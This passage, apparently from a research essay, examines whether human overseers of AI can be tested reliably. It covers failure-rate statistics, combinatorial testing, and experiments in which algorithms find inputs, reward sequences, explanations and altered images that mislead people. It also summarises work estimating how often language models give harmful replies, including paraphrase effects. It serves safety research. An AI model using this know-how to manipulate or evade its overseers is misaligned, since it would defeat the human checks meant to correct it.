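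They also considered whether a vote among separately written programs could replace the long test. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody.

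The same could happen with two different overseers. Suppose each fails on one query in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one query in 10⁸. But if one query in a million fools both, 30,000 joint tests have a 97 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The developer would then see nothing to contradict independence, and would report a joint failure rate 100 times too low.

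Both papers assume that test inputs arrive the same way as inputs in real use, and an attacker who chooses the real inputs breaks this assumption. Butler and Finelli's basic calculation also assumes that trials are independent and that the probability of failure is the same for each input. A person who gets bored, learns from earlier queries or remembers yesterday's argument violates both conditions.

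Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had set a fixed numerical limit. The claims a tester can make depend on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main weakness was increasingly uncertainty about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and answer key. Human overseers haven't become faster in the same way.

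Their earlier paper also describes a practical way round the problem, which is to design the surrounding system to tolerate a less reliable part. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers could check one overseer against that rate in 250 hours, but the result would cover only queries that arrive by chance.

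### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

A different method estimates how much of the input distribution a sample has missed. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it. The method divides the number of kinds of input that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample size. The result estimates the probability that the next input drawn will be of a kind not in the sample.

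The list of 10⁸ equally likely queries shows why this works. After 10⁸ random draws, about 37 million queries have come up exactly once. Dividing that by the number of draws gives 37 per cent, which is also the share of the list that has never come up. The tester can calculate this figure without knowing how long the list is.

The software researcher Marcel Böhme brought the method to program testing in *STADS* (2018), borrowing from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to find. A "species" might be a branch of the program that an input causes to run. The chance of discovering a new species measures the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, this chance is an upper limit on the probability that the next test will. This is because an error would count as a new species, so finding one can't be more likely than finding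 a new species of any kind.

For an overseer, the species could be kinds of reaction. Suppose a psychologist sorts 10,000 answers by the reasoning behind them and finds 12 kinds that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next query will produce a new kind of reasoning is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12 per cent. New kinds of reasoning would be a useful warning even if every answer so far had been correct.

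The guarantee behind the estimate is much weaker than the rule of three. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, for any distribution, the error from N independent draws is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln 80/N) with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 draws this is about 5 percentage points, far larger than the 0.12 per cent. For 10⁸ draws it is still about 5 in 10,000, some 17,000 times the limit of 3 in 100 million that the rule of three gives for failures. A certificate needs the guarantee, even though the actual error is often far smaller and *STADS* reports that the estimator comes close to the best available in practice.

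Recent papers extend the method to AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum amount of data for each situation a system may face, so it can also count situations that testers have seen too rarely. That would suit a person whose answers vary, because one good answer to a query is weak evidence about their next answer to it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers testing in which developers check the results after every test and decide whether to continue. At each step, it gives an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a substantially new kind of failure.

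All these estimates assume independent draws from a fixed source. An attacker who knows which kinds of query the testers have covered can send a kind they haven't, so a new kind is certain to appear, whatever the estimate was. The result also depends on how the psychologist sorts the answers. If a subtle manipulation produces reasoning that looks ordinary, the psychologist will assign the answer to a familiar kind, and the count won't rise.

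### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

All the limits above treat a test as a pass or a failure. Researchers who study language models have learned more from each query by measuring how likely it is to produce a harmful answer. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a query can carry some risk even if its first answer is harmless. Researchers can use these measurements from many queries to try to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

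Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their main method has four steps:

1. They measure p for each of several hundred test queries.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
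4. They extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to the worst query in a large deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare maxima such as record floods. The line holds only if the risks follow a suitable pattern in the far tail, where the testers have no data.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts came that close, and 34 per cent were too low. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the samples, because checking the forecasts on millions or billions of queries would have cost too much.

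Measuring small probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the requests.

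Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers a tenth of the time and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples.

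Neither method is easy to apply to a person. Asking someone 1,000 queries a hundred times each would take only 833 hours, but by the second round they would recognise the queries and might repeat their earlier answers. The faster method also requires an unsafe copy of the overseer and the exact probability that the original would give each answer. A developer could apply both methods to a model trained to respond as the overseer would, but the forecast would then be about the model rather than the overseer.

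Small changes in wording can also change a test's result. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. People may be less sensitive to wording than language models, but a tester who clears one version of a question still can't assume that the result holds for its paraphrases.

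The forecasts also assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, but acknowledge that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. They mention deliberately searching for failures as an alternative, though this can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. That drawback doesn't apply when an overseer faces an adversary, because the adversary can run the same search and send whatever it finds.

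## Covering a large set with fewer tests

Random sampling doesn't use any information about how the queries on a list are related. Software engineers usually have some of this information about their inputs. They may know which inputs a program handles in the same way, how many settings must combine to trigger a typical fault, or how large an input must be before faults appear. This lets them claim more from 1,000 chosen tests than the rule of three allows for 1,000 random ones. The stronger claims depend on assumptions about the program, and a developer who uses these methods to test an overseer needs those assumptions to hold for a person.

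### One test for a whole class

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that a tester expects to succeed or fail together. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes such classes as the traditional way to handle inputs with a continuous range of values. If the program is right for one value in the class, testers assume it is right for the rest.

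Suppose a developer sorts 10⁸ queries into 10,000 equal classes and tests one query from each, which takes 83 hours at 30 seconds a query. If the classes are sound and the overseer passes every test, the list contains no attack. If the developer instead tested 10,000 queries chosen at random and the overseer passed them all, the developer could claim only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, so up to 30,000 queries could still be attacks. But if one class is unsound and contains a single attack among its 10,000 queries, the test of that class has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it.

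*Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications* (Gaudel and Le Gall, 2008) formalizes the assumption as a uniformity hypothesis. In its main example, a program stores numbers in a container, and six rules define what the program should do. One rule covers a search for the most recently added number, and another covers a search for any other number. A tester who assumes that each rule defines a class needs only six tests, one for each rule.

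Gaudel and Le Gall think such classes are often too broad. A tester can split them by asking what happens next under the rules. If the number is not the last one added, the rest of the container may be empty, have the number on top, or hold it further down, and each case gets its own test. Splitting without limit generally leads back to an infinite set of tests. In their experience, one or two rounds of splitting are enough to satisfy test engineers.

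Like exhaustive testing, this works only if the program is consistent and the tester can check its results. Gaudel and Le Gall therefore rule out any hidden internal state that affects the results, and they warn that "a totally erratic system, or a diabolic one" may pass a set of tests and fail later. A person's mood and memory are such hidden states, and an overseer made dishonest by an attack is comparable to a diabolic system.

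With software, a tester can sometimes replace the assumption with a proof. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 programs that AI agents had written for graphics processors. Each had passed the usual check, which runs the program on random inputs and compares its output with that of a trusted version. The paper's tool, Dirigo, traces the program's calculations, picks one output position and works backwards to every input that can affect it. A solver then searches for input values that would make the two versions differ at that position. Dirigo found 600 faulty programs, or 8.6 per cent, although many are near-copies of one another.

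One of the faulty programs added up only half of the numbers it should have. A later step converted the right and wrong totals to almost the same value, so random inputs had almost no chance of exposing the fault. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest error was a twentieth of the check's tolerance.

Dirigo makes its own class assumption, that a fault visible at one output position is usually visible at most others. Biberstein and colleagues tested this on the 226 programs whose faults the solver had found. In 218 of them, the first position examined revealed the fault. The rarest fault affected about one position in 1,000, and the tool found it only after 1,289 positions.

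Nobody can trace a person's reasoning backwards to every query that might have produced an answer, so a developer has to guess which queries belong together. Paraphrases seem the safest guess. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) tested a pair of paraphrases by asking people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
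| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds that nobody is | 72% of 152 people |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that all 600 die | 22% of 155 people |

The numbers of survivors are the same in both rows, but the majority choice reversed. Each person saw only one version, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently under the other wording. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people. The wording again moved choices in the same direction, but the effect was about half as large.

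The two versions are arguably not strict paraphrases, since "200 people will be saved" leaves open whether some of the others might also survive. If so, the tester's problem is worse, because the tester would have put both wordings in one class without noticing the difference.

The experiment shows that someone who controls the wording can control what most readers choose. It does not demonstrate an attack, because neither choice is plainly wrong. On a bounded list, the developer can include both wordings as separate queries, which multiplies the number of tests by the number of wordings. Alternatively, the developer can use software to rewrite every query into one standard form before the overseer sees it. This makes the answers consistent, but if the standard form is misleading, it will mislead the overseer every time.

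### Combinations of a few factors

Many failures occur only when several conditions hold at once. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of settings would catch this failure, which testing each setting separately could miss. Each test covers many pairs, so covering them all takes surprisingly few tests.

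Suppose a query can vary in three ways. It can describe lives saved or deaths, put the gamble first or last, and come from a named expert or an anonymous source. That makes eight possible queries, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Wording | Gamble | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lives saved | First | Expert |
| 2 | Lives saved | Last | Anonymous |
| 3 | Deaths | First | Anonymous |
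| 4 | Deaths | Last | Expert |

Every pair of columns contains all four possible combinations of their values. If an expert's name misleads people only when the wording is about deaths, test 4 can reveal the problem. But none of the four tests will reveal it if the gamble also has to come first, because no test combines all three conditions.

The saving grows with the size of the query. A form with ten slots, each of which can hold ten values, has 10¹⁰ possible inputs. It has 45 pairs of slots, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of slots, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests.

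| What the tests cover | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests | Time for one person at 30 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 4,500 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| Every triple | 120,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 hours |
| Every set of four | 2.1 million | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| Every set of five | 25.2 million | 100,000 | 833 hours |
| Every set of six | 210 million | 1 million | 4.2 working years |
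| All ten slots | 10 billion | 10 billion | about 41,700 working years |

Real test sets are larger than these lower limits because some repetition is unavoidable. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers every pair of values in 180 tests when each input has ten possible values, and they expect a typical set to be two or three times the lower limit.

Testing every combination of values for every set of t factors is called t-way coverage. If no failure involves more than t factors, finding no failures this way is as good as finding none in an exhaustive search, provided that each factor has few possible values and the order of events doesn't matter. The method therefore depends on how many factors combine to cause real failures.

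Kuhn, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and his colleagues gathered failure records to find out how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. All-pairs testing could have detected 97 per cent of those flaws, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70 per cent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. The team also reviewed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. Across all the software they reviewed, no failure involved more than four to six conditions.

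All-pairs testing was not always enough. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, it found over 80 per cent of two kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

Later NIST summaries report the same limit. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* adds data on network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance module, although researchers had planted the errors in the module. *Our Research Program* puts the maximum at six variables "in thousands of failure reports". *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, reports that in several studies, covering combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught, but it cautions that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

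These records contain only failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. A fault that needs eight conditions will seldom occur by chance, and an engineer who sees it may never work out the cause. The count excludes more than two-thirds of the medical recalls for lack of detail, and complicated failures may be overrepresented among them. These gaps matter little to a hospital, which encounters settings as they come up, but an adversary would search for the rare combinations that cause a failure.

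An attack on the ten-slot form might need particular values in seven slots. A million tests that cover every combination of values in any six slots would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including that attack.

One reason software faults involve few factors is that a programmer has to write the conditions into the code. People don't read by rules that someone wrote, so this reason doesn't apply to their errors. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) varied a message's source, the clarity of its arguments and the importance of the reader's decision. When the decision mattered little, people relied on the source. When it mattered and the arguments clearly contradicted what the source's reputation suggested, they followed the arguments. When it mattered and the arguments were ambiguous, the source also affected how they interpreted the arguments. Describing that pattern takes three factors, so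 all-pairs testing might miss it. A single experiment can't show how many factors human errors usually involve, and neither can the software records.

The method also needs queries that look like forms, because in free text every word is a slot. With a vocabulary of 10,000, covering all pairs of words in a six-word question takes at least 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ tests, or 417 working years. Even then, the results would not show how an overseer handles a sentence whose effect depends on three or more of its words, such as "The first date is not earlier", which depends on more than three.

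All-pairs testing is better suited to the fixed features around the text, such as font size, the order of the answers, the name of the source and the hour of the shift. For one fixed question, a developer could use it to cover ten such features with ten settings each in an hour or two. The developer would learn something useful about presentation, but nothing about the other questions on the list.

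### Small cases first

Programs that handle lists, trees or maps can receive inputs of any size. One way to test them is to try every input up to a modest size limit. The justification is the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that a high proportion of faults show up in some small input. Gaudel and Le Gall's stronger version, which they call a regularity hypothesis, is that if a program passes every test up to the limit, it passes all tests.

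Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the idea in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* using mutants, copies of a correct program that each contain one small deliberate fault. One of their programs removes an item from a search tree, a branching structure that keeps items in order. There are 15 trees with up to three items and three possible items to remove, which makes 45 inputs. Trees of up to five items were enough to run every line of the program, but catching all the faulty mutants required trees of up to six. Even with up to seven items, there were only 41,300 inputs, which a computer could generate in under ten seconds.

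Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the experiment on 20 benchmark problems written as sets of logical rules. They measured size by the number of different names and numbers in the input. The share of mutants caught rose at very different speeds:

| Problem | Size of input and share of mutants caught |
| --- | --- |
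| Finding what can be reached in a network | size 1: 25%; size 2: 96%; size 3: 100% |
| Colouring a map-like graph | size 2: 22%; size 3: 43%; size 4: 95% |
| Extracting information with a grammar | size 10: 1%; size 11: 26%; size 12: 47%; size 13: 75% |
| Finding a way through a labyrinth | size 6: 6%; size 7: 7%; size 8: 94% |

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so tests often can't catch 100 per cent of mutants. When the curve levels off, Oetsch and colleagues take it as a hint that the tests have caught nearly everything, and then check the remaining mutants by hand. In the labyrinth problem, the curve levelled off at size seven, just before it jumped to 94 per cent, so a tester who relied on the curve alone could have stopped too soon.

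They consider the hypothesis well supported for these programs. They also prove that no general method can decide whether passing every input up to a given size means a program is correct, even for a simple class of logical rules. Gaudel and Le Gall advise testers to look inside the program before choosing the limit. For example, if a list has room for 100 items, a fault may appear at item 101.

Systematic testing doesn't always beat random testing. *Testing Container Classes* (Sharma, Gligoric and colleagues, 2011) compared random tests with a method that skips any structure whose shape it has already explored, even if the values differ. Across 13 programs, random tests did better on four and the systematic method on five, with no clear winner on the rest. The random tests also found three real bugs that more advanced techniques had missed in earlier studies.

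A developer using Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer doesn't need the small-scope hypothesis for single queries, because testing short queries and then permitting only short queries requires no inference about long ones. The developer does need the hypothesis if the overseer remembers earlier queries, because nobody can test all the long histories. With 1,000 allowed queries, there are a million ordered pairs, which would take one person 8.3 working years to go through. After testing the pairs, the developer would still have to assume that any failure that occurs after ten or 500 queries would already have occurred after two.

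A short test can't show how fatigue, persuasion and trust build up in human overseers over many queries, however thoroughly it covers short histories. Two queries won't tire an overseer. A six-step argument may persuade only a reader who has accepted the first five steps. An anonymous source that has been right 50 times may get less scrutiny the fifty-first time.

### Whether the list of attacks is complete

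A developer who tests by class eventually has to defend the list of classes. Wei Dai raised this problem in an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had proposed that an overseer, helped by copies of an AI model, should inspect successive versions of that model for attacks during training. They were discussing how to inspect models rather than how to test people, but Dai's objection applies to both.

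Dai asked what looking for attacks would involve, and how Hubinger could be sure of catching them all without raising too many false alarms. He doubted that ruling out one class of attack would help much. A strong argument, he thought, would need to "exhaustively list all possible classes of attack" and show that the overseer could catch each one. He added that even a crude training process, given enough computing power, might eventually find any attack that remained.

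Hubinger agreed about the list. He was optimistic that better understanding would make it possible, because the overseer could then approve only models it could verify were being transparent to it. It would not have to recognise every kind of deception, since any model it could not verify would fail. He admitted that how to do this was still a very open question. He expected the crude but powerful training process to change models slowly enough for an earlier, trusted version to help catch the problem. Dai was less sure, because people sometimes improve things in sudden leaps.

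To test a person by classes of query, the developer needs a complete list of the ways a query can mislead someone, and no sorting of the queries produces that list. The developer can easily place every allowed query in a class by sorting them by topic and putting the leftovers into a class called "other". But the developer has no reason to expect the queries in "other" to behave alike, and a topic class may contain a query that misleads through its rhythm or layout.

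Hubinger's answer suggests allowing only queries that the developer can show to be harmless. This is easy only for queries that a computer could answer without the overseer. For the rest, the developer would need a theory of how people make mistakes good enough to rule out every way the overseer could reach a wrong answer. Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, and he expected the human to drop out of the process fairly early.

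Without such a theory, a developer can still use known weaknesses to choose tests. The tests should vary framing, order and the name of a source, because an attacker would vary them too. Passing shows only that the overseer correctly handled the combinations the developer thought of, on the days of the tests.

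## Images and choice tasks: machine-found inputs that mislead people

A developer who works from a list of known human weaknesses will test only for those. An algorithm can search for others, but it has to try a great many inputs and measure the response to each. People answer too slowly for that, so several research teams have run the search on a model that stands in for people, then shown the inputs it found to real people.

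### A stand-in for the player

The closest experiment to the attack that Saunders's overseer might face comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their method has four steps:

1. They collect the choices of people who play a simple game under ordinary conditions.
2. They train a small neural network to predict a player's next choice from everything that has happened in the game so far. This network is the stand-in.
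3. They freeze the stand-in and train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls one part of the game, such as when rewards arrive, and scores points when the stand-in behaves as the researchers want. It improves by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps.
4. They run the adversary on new people. In two of the three games, the stand-in tracks the person's choices as they play, and the adversary uses that record to pick its next move.

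In the first game, players choose between two squares 100 times. After each choice they see either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares would pay. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it can't favor one square by giving it more rewards.

In the second task, players see 350 shapes. They press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do not press it for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary can change only the order of the shapes.

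The third is a ten-round game of trust. In each round, the player receives 20 units and may send some to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns any portion of it. If the player sends 10 units, the trustee gets 30, and returning a third leaves both with 20. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal.

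| Game | Adversary's options each time | People used to train the stand-in | New people tested | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two squares | 4 | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target square 70% of the time | 50%, if players had no preference |
| Shapes | 2 | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per player | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust, selfish version | 5 | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned significantly more | A trustee who repaid at random |
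| Trust, fair version | 5 | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap in earnings | A trustee who repaid at random |

In the game with two squares, the adversary usually began by rewarding the target square. Once a player had settled on it, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If a player tended to try the other square once and then go back, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after the player had left it. An auditor who checked the totals would have found 25 rewards for each square.

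These players may have been reasoning sensibly. The square they came to prefer had probably produced a reward more often when they tried it, because the adversary had arranged for them to miss the other square's rewards. An overseer who reasoned carefully from the same evidence would also be misled, so training in better reasoning might not help.

The 50 per cent in the table is a weaker comparison than a control group would have been. The shape game does have a random-order comparison, and the effect there is small. Players made 23 per cent more errors against the adversary than with random order, but still got more than 96 per cent of the shapes right. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 errors or more, so the figures are for the more attentive players. The adversary had no information about how the individual was playing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when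 people slip more often, but spread them out so that players could not just stay alert for a short stretch.

The selfish trustee made generous repayments in the early rounds, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. A program found this strategy with no instructions except to maximise its earnings.

The attack was weaker on people than on the stand-in. In the game with two squares, the stand-in chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, and about three-quarters of the adversary's advantage over an even split carried over to people. The attack's success depends heavily on how closely the stand-in matches the person. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. Q-learning chose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the stand-in for people chose it only 58.1 per cent of the time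 against the same adversary.

### A safe list in an unsafe order

The shape game has a bounded set of two inputs, a circle and a triangle. A tester could show an overseer each shape for 30 seconds and finish an exhaustive search in a minute. Neither shape is an attack, so a certificate for single inputs would be correct. Yet the adversary caused extra errors using only those two shapes, in their usual proportions.

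A certificate for single inputs therefore does not cover a session. Testing every session is impossible even here, because 350 shapes, 35 of them rare, can come in about 10⁴⁸ orders. The developer also cannot assume that earlier inputs make no difference, because they did in all three games.

Some changes to the system would help more than further testing:

- Software could shuffle the queries before the overseer sees them. That is the random-order condition of the shape game, in which players averaged 9.5 errors. But shuffling works only for queries that can wait. A question that depends on the overseer's last answer has to come after it.
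- The developer could keep the overseer's answers from anyone who might choose later queries. The adversary in the game with two squares relied on knowing what each player had just done. The one in the shape game didn't, so secrecy alone would not have stopped it.
- A different person could answer each query. A trustee who meets each player only once can't earn their trust first and exploit it later. For a large list this would take an enormous number of people, although a model that imitates the overseer could start afresh every time.

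The timing of inputs may also matter. *Position* (2025), a paper on people who make decisions with AI advice, introduces a timing-based attack to illustrate weaknesses that arise from the sequence of a person's actions.

### Misleading explanations on a single screen

An attacker doesn't always need a sequence. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied the same general method to a screen that many overseers might recognise. The screen shows a case, an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that gives each fact about the case a number for how strongly it counted for or against the recommendation.

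In one of Li and Yin's four tasks, participants read eight facts about a defendant and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Li and Yin first collected decisions from 80 people, who judged 15 cases each, and trained a model that predicted such decisions with 79 per cent accuracy. They then searched for explanations that would lead the model to predict a decision of "will reoffend" for black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white ones. They kept the facts and the recommendation the same, and the altered numbers in each explanation still had to add up in favour of the recommendation.

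New participants saw either the altered explanations or ordinary ones from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. In the reoffending task, 92 people saw the altered version, 89 saw SHAP and 71 saw LIME. The other tasks were to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 and to judge whether a text was biased or toxic. Li and Yin report that the altered explanations could significantly reduce the fairness of people's decisions across groups, and that people generally noticed nothing wrong with them. The same method, when used to find explanations that would help people, improved their decisions in most tasks.

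About 1,200 decisions were enough to build the stand-in for the reoffending task, and the attacker needed no access to the AI system that made the recommendations. The input set is also large. Even if software rounded each of the eight numbers in an explanation to one of ten levels, there would be 10⁸ possible explanations for a single defendant, which is as many queries as Christiano is willing to trust in total.

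### Pictures and the eye

Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, give the wrong label. An algorithm can calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the wrong label's score. After a few rounds of these changes, the network can label a school bus as an ostrich, though the picture looks almost the same to a person. Nobody can do that calculation on a brain, but a change that makes several networks mislabel a picture often has the same effect on another network that wasn't used in the search.

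Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool computer vision networks also mislead people. They added a layer to the networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then altered pictures to fool ten networks at once. Then 38 people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage).

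A change might cause errors just by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers added the same pattern of changes upside down, which hardly affected the networks. They also showed people pictures that matched neither answer, such as an aeroplane altered to make the networks more likely to label it a dog, and made them choose between cat and dog. People picked the intended wrong answer more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, so the changes did more than degrade the picture.

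People also made more errors with the altered pictures than with the upside-down control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment analyses the same data, so it does not count as a replication.

Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this with 50 people who could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with the altered pictures and 8.9 per cent with the control. They note that the changes may have covered up details that people need to tell the animals apart.

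Veerabadran and colleagues' other experiments used much smaller changes than the 2018 experiment. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, they used limits from 2 to 16, while the 2018 experiment changed values by up to 32 or 40. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each altered towards a different label. For 98 of them, the labels were "cat" and "truck". In some blocks of questions, these people chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither choice was right.

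People chose the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all sizes of change. With the smallest change, they chose it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that had not been used in the search. People made relatively few mistakes when they had to say what a single altered picture showed.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points, a tester would need about 4,900 answers from an overseer, which would take about 41 hours at 30 seconds per answer. A test that only counts wrong answers would never detect the shift, because neither answer is wrong on questions like these.

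### Robust networks find much stronger changes

The effects grew when researchers searched with "robust" networks. A robust network is trained on altered pictures, so small changes fool it less easily, and the changes that do fool it tend to look meaningful to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter pictures and showed the results to 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then chose from nine labels, including dog, frog and crab.

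They measured the total size of a change by squaring the change in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With colour values from 0 to 1, they set the limit at 30. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of 30 would alter every value by about 8 per cent of its range if it were spread evenly, or it could turn a black patch of 17 by 17 pixels white.

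At this limit, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong label, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Changes of the same size from ordinary networks had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal. The method also worked 55 per cent of the time on photographs from the internet and social media. In follow-up tests of disruption, varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

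A photo of a dog altered until most people call it a cat can mislead an overseer, even if one could argue that it has become a picture of a cat and so nobody is mistaken about the picture. An overseer who uses a camera image to check what is in a room would conclude that it contains a cat, as the attacker intended, when it contains a dog.

The size of the input is a bigger limit on what the experiment shows. Each picture consists of 150,528 numbers, whereas Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer would see a couple of dozen pixels at most, so an attacker would have far less to manipulate. Gaziv and colleagues therefore give developers a good reason to restrict what overseers see, but no evidence that a list of tiny inputs contains an attack.

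### How well the networks stand in for people

Most work from 2025 and 2026 extends these experiments rather than repeating them. Two papers support the contrast between robust and ordinary networks or extend it to brain activity. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses brain scans and reports a similar contrast in network-based models of the human visual system. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) is about changes to pictures that steer activity in the visual cortex of non-human primates.

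The most recent experiment is less favourable to using robust networks as stand-ins for people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the best robust networks and searched for pictures that two of them would confidently label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They found 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each picture received ten judgements.

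Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50 per cent, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with the person. The experiment showed that none of the four was noticeably better than the others, even though the pictures weren't ambiguous to people. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

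Gaziv's and Reznik's results are compatible, because a stand-in can lead an attacker to some inputs that mislead people and still be wrong about many others. Those errors needn't stop an attacker, who can try 100 candidates on real people and keep the one that works. But a developer who wants to show that no attack exists needs the stand-in to reveal every input that would mislead the person. If the stand-in and the person fail on different inputs, a search of the stand-in that finds nothing can't show that no input would mislead the person.

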